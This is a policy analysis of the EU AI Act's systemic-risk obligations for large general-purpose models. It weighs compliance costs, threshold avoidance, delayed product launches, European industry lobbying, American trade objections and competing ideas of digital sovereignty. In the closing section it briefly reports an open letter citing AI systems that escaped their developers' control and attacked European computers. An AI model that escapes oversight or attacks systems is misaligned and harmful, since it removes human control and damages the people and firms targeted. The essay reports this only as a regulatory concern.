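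The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports another estimate, that a company with 50 workers whose AI tool counts as high-risk would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. These may be fair complaints about the high-risk rules, but they are not evidence about Article 55.

#### Help for smaller firms

The EU has tried to reduce the burden on small companies, although little of this relief applies to developers of systemic-risk models. Under the Code of Practice, a small or medium-sized firm may write a less detailed Model Report, but it must still do the testing that the report describes.

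The German AI association KIBV (2026) complained that the Act's support for small firms left out an important group, the "small mid-caps" that have just outgrown the small-firm category. The Digital Omnibus now extends some of that support to them. The European Commission gives simplified technical documentation as an example, but the Act offers this for high-risk systems.

The new company might qualify as a small firm, because a few dozen engineers can train a large model on rented chips. Mistral, which investors valued at €21 billion in September 2026, is probably too large for any of the categories that get help.

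### Whether firms stop short of the threshold

A developer can avoid these costs by staying below 10^25 FLOP, so the rules could hold back European firms even if they never apply to them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the word "avoision" for conduct on the border between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, and argues that high compliance costs make such conduct attractive. Ending a training run at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP would be legal avoidance.

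If many firms were trying to stay under the threshold, their models would bunch just below it. Several recent models come close, but their developers have not behaved as if they were trying to stay under. DeepSeek added a lot of post-training to V4-Pro when pre-training alone had left it only 3% below the threshold. Mistral trained Large 4 for another three weeks after the preview, and it plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

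Most other European developers are too far below the threshold for it to affect their plans. Aleph Alpha, for example, would be very unlikely to train a model thirty times larger if the threshold were removed.

This evidence cannot rule out that the rules kept some companies from being founded. An investor who hears that Europe regulates large models heavily may invest elsewhere without working out that compliance would have cost a few per cent. The size of any such effect is unknown, and a higher threshold would not necessarily change the investor's impression.

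### Costs that reach European users

A firm that owes a legal duty may pass the burden on to others, as happens with taxes. A shop pays the tax on a bottle of wine to the state, but its customers bear some of the cost if the shop raises the price. An American provider could likewise charge Europeans more, or release its models in Europe later or not at all.

Price is the least likely of these, since even €5 million per model is a trivial sum for a laboratory with millions of European users. Delay is a more serious worry. When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that build on them.

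Europeans have waited for AI products before, or gone without them:

| Product | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | Reached the EU two months after about 180 other countries | Questions from the Irish data protection regulator |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Apple held it back from European iPhones until 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
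| Meta's multimodal Llama models, 2024 | Meta did not offer them in the EU | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment, chiefly data protection law according to press reports |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Users outside the United States faced restrictions on access | A decision of the US administration |

Nobody involved in these cases blamed the systemic-risk duties. The first three predate August 2025, when the duties began to apply, although Meta may also have had the coming AI Act in mind. They show that EU law can delay a product, and that American firms will hold one back if they dislike the legal risk. The systemic-risk rules may well have the same effect eventually.

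The 2026 case is different because the restriction came from Washington. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the "kill switch", a foreign state's power to cut off a service, was no longer hypothetical. The clearest example so far of Europeans losing access to the best models had nothing to do with European regulation.

European users also get something in return for any costs they bear. A bank that builds on an American model benefits if the provider has looked for dangerous behaviour before release and has to report serious incidents afterwards, since few banks could do this work themselves.

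### What European industry has asked for

European companies have complained about the AI Act for years, but many of their complaints concern rules other than the systemic-risk duties, or drafts that never became law.

#### The fight over foundation models in 2023

The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 placed obligations on every "foundation model", roughly what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, and had no compute threshold. In an open letter headed *Artificial Intelligence*, European companies warned that the draft would jeopardise "Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They objected in particular to heavy regulation of foundation models regardless of their use. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”* describes a later joint statement with a similar message, which the trade body DigitalEurope helped to organise.

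In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed in a joint paper that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France had a company to protect in Mistral, then six months old, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha, which was still trying to compete in large models.

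The three governments got part of what they wanted. The final Act limits the heavy duties to the largest models and lets providers show compliance through a voluntary code, but the duties are binding and carry fines. The complaints of 2023 are therefore poor evidence about the present rules, which would barely affect most European developers.

#### The letters of July 2025

On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, more than 40 chief executives asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) lists Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and Mistral among their companies. Days earlier, start-ups including Synthesia and Lovable had made a similar request in a separate letter, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI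 Act* (2025).

The chief executives wanted to delay the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. OODA Loop's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral ask EU to delay start of AI Act rules* reports that one of their main grievances was that the Commission had not yet delivered guidelines and standards, including the Code of Practice. The complaint was reasonable, since companies would soon have to comply without knowing what compliance required, but it was about timing. An aircraft maker or a bank also has much more to fear from the high-risk rules than from Article 55, which would apply to it only if it trained a very large model.

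The Commission would not consider a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. A year later, the Omnibus postponed only the high-risk rules.

#### Mistral's position

Mistral signed the request for a pause and, within weeks, said it would follow the Code of Practice. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* lists it with OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that agreed at once. The two decisions are broadly consistent, because Mistral wanted more time while the instructions were missing and accepted them once they were published.

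Mistral's signature is some evidence that it finds the safety chapter bearable, because it could have signed only some chapters, as xAI did, or none, as Meta did. But Mistral may have signed because European banks and governments like to buy from companies that follow the rules, or because it did not expect to have a systemic-risk model soon.

In its 2026 white paper, a "playbook" for European AI, Mistral AI uses part of one bullet point to ask the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds" for general-purpose AI. The Act already defines one, so Mistral presumably wants it clearer, higher, or both. Mistral also wants a single European platform for reporting incidents, fewer overlaps between the AI Act and other digital laws, and access for model developers to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

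Most of the paper concerns other obstacles. Mistral proposes a visa that would bring AI researchers to Europe within 15 working days, and wants governments to tax employees' stock options only when they sell the shares. It notes that Europe has 5% of the world's venture capital funds and the United States 52%. It also wants EU institutions to use European AI whenever a viable option exists. Mistral has a reason to be polite about EU laws because it is asking governments for contracts. Even so, Article 55 is probably not among its main problems, since the paper gives it only half a sentence.

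#### Complaints about other rules

The *Joint Letter* from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, asks the Commission to delay the high-risk obligations because the technical standards are late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also has high-risk systems in mind when she criticises the Act for overregulation. She thinks the Omnibus buys time without solving the underlying problem.

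Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on interviews with companies, concludes that the AI Act is "not the main obstacle". Companies struggled more where the Act overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services. The full study draws on only 15 interviews and a workshop, so it cannot show how common these views are, but its findings match complaints that companies have made in public.

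The French government made the request that bears most directly on the systemic-risk duties when it asked for a new threshold in January 2025. It also wanted the EU to extend the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant technology companies, most of them American, to the whole AI value chain, as Bertuzzi and Comte report. France was therefore asking the EU to relax rules that might affect Mistral while regulating Mistral's largest competitors more heavily.

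### The American complaint

American politicians and defenders of the rules agree that most of the burden falls on foreign firms, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. In August 2025, President Trump said that digital taxes and digital regulations were "designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" and spared China's largest companies.

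Neither was talking mainly about systemic-risk models. Trump's statement concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets. The US government's usual objection to AI rules is that they slow innovation. It opposed an international agreement on AI safety for the same reason, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. xAI and Meta also did not emphasize their nationality when they rejected some or all of the Code.

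An American official could easily use Epoch AI's list of mostly American models to accuse the EU of discrimination. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, identical rules can count as discrimination if they shift competition in favour of domestic firms.

Europe treats a French model and an American model of the same size alike, except that the American provider must appoint a representative. This comparison is a better test than the list of firms covered. American firms train most of the world's largest models, so any rule about the largest models will apply mostly to them, whether or not lawmakers had them in mind.

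It also matters why lawmakers chose 10^25. In December 2023, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered all six companies on The Future Society's list. At 10^25, only OpenAI and possibly Inflection remained. The higher threshold therefore spared Google, Anthropic and Microsoft for a while, which would be an odd result if the aim had been to catch American firms. (It soon helped Mistral too, whose first large model appeared two months later.)

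The complaint would be much stronger if the Commission now raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek would probably all fall below it, and almost all the firms still covered would be American. There would also be a record of French and German officials asking for the change to help local firms. Weak compliance by Chinese providers could have a similar effect, because American firms would then be paying to comply with rules that some of their competitors ignore.

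The systemic-risk rules could expose European developers to American retaliation, whether or not a trade complaint against the rules would have legal merit. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in response to EU digital rules, and named Mistral among the companies that had benefited from access to the American market. Retaliation could therefore harm Mistral over a duty it did not even owe. Defenders of the rules would be wise not to advertise that the burden falls mostly on foreign firms, since American negotiators could use that point against them.

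### Governing foreign models or building European ones

People who disagree about whether the rules threaten European sovereignty often define sovereignty differently. Some mean Europe's power to govern the AI that Europeans use, and others mean its capacity to build its own AI.

#### The power to govern

If sovereignty is the power to govern, the rules are consistent with it even though many of the firms they cover are foreign. Europe needs rules for models made in California and Hangzhou because it did not make them. Without such rules, companies abroad would decide alone which risks Europeans should run.

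Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes Brussels as the world's top AI regulator since August 2026. Its influence may extend beyond Europe because companies often find it simpler to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate product for the European market, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* cites examples from competition policy, data protection and environmental standards. Scholars have only begun to ask whether the AI Act will have the same effect.

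There are some signs that leading developers find duties of this kind acceptable. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and confirm that models are safe. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei described had been binding in the EU for a year, although he did not mention Europe.

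The power to govern has two limits. The first is staff. The unit that evaluates models for the Commission had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The second is that a regulator can order a company to withdraw a model but not to supply one. When the American government restricted access to Fable 5, the AI Act gave the Commission no way to restore it. People who worry about this dependence want Europe to have its own models.

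#### The capacity to build

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made this case in an October 2026 essay called "Build or surrender". According to Constantin, Mensch argues that Europe already pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, and that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, adds that companies now spend part of their engineering budgets on AI models, and that this money leaves Europe if no European models exist.

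Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argues instead that the larger gains come from applying frontier AI. People who share her view should worry less about Mistral's compliance costs than about delays to American models, because their plan depends on those models. Mensch has the opposite priorities, and a delay to a foreign model might even bring Mistral some customers.

On the same day as Mensch's essay, 59 European scientists and business leaders published an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) names the AI researcher Yann LeCun among them. The signatories want simpler digital laws, but they mostly ask for capital, computing power and research institutions. They write that Europe "can no longer be satisfied with simply regulating the technologies invented by others".

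That sentence points to the most serious weakness in the argument based on who is covered. The rules burden few European firms because Europe builds few large models, which is what people like Mensch complain about. If the planned gigafactories succeed and five European companies train models to rival the best American ones, all five will have to meet all the systemic-risk obligations. The argument therefore works only while Europe lacks the capacity it wants.

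A better defence of the rules is that their cost, a million euros or even five million, will not stop a company that can afford to compete at the frontier, wherever it has its headquarters. Getting chips and capital is a much larger obstacle, and Europe can address it while keeping the safety duties. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* calls for Europe to promote the Code of Practice as a global baseline and also to build a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models. Such an institution would presumably owe the systemic-risk duties itself if it put its models on the market.

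The cost argument doesn't rule out real conflicts. A new company with €20 million would find compliance expensive, which is a good reason to give it a quick way out of the obligations if its model is far from the frontier. The Commission can also order any provider, including a European one, to restrict or withdraw a model. If the Commission found that Large 4 made cyberattacks too easy and ordered Mistral to withdraw it, Europe would be using its power to govern in a way that reduced its own capacity to build models.

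#### Whether full enforcement helps European companies

The November 2026 open letter that asked the EU to verify providers' declarations also called for full enforcement of the rules. Its signatories include The Future Society, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow up its questions to providers with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also expect these measures to benefit European companies.

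This is plausible for companies that use AI. The signatories point to models that can carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and to systems that escaped their developers' control and attacked European computers. A European manufacturer is more likely to be the victim of such an attack than to have developed the model that carried it out. The manufacturer gains from safer models and pays little or nothing for compliance with Article 55.

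For Mistral, the benefit depends on how evenly the AI Office enforces the rules. Its nearest competitors include Chinese developers of open models. If the AI Office checks every developer, they all have similar compliance costs. If it mostly questions the firms that respond to it, Mistral pays for evaluations that some of its competitors skip, and European customers can still download those competitors' models.
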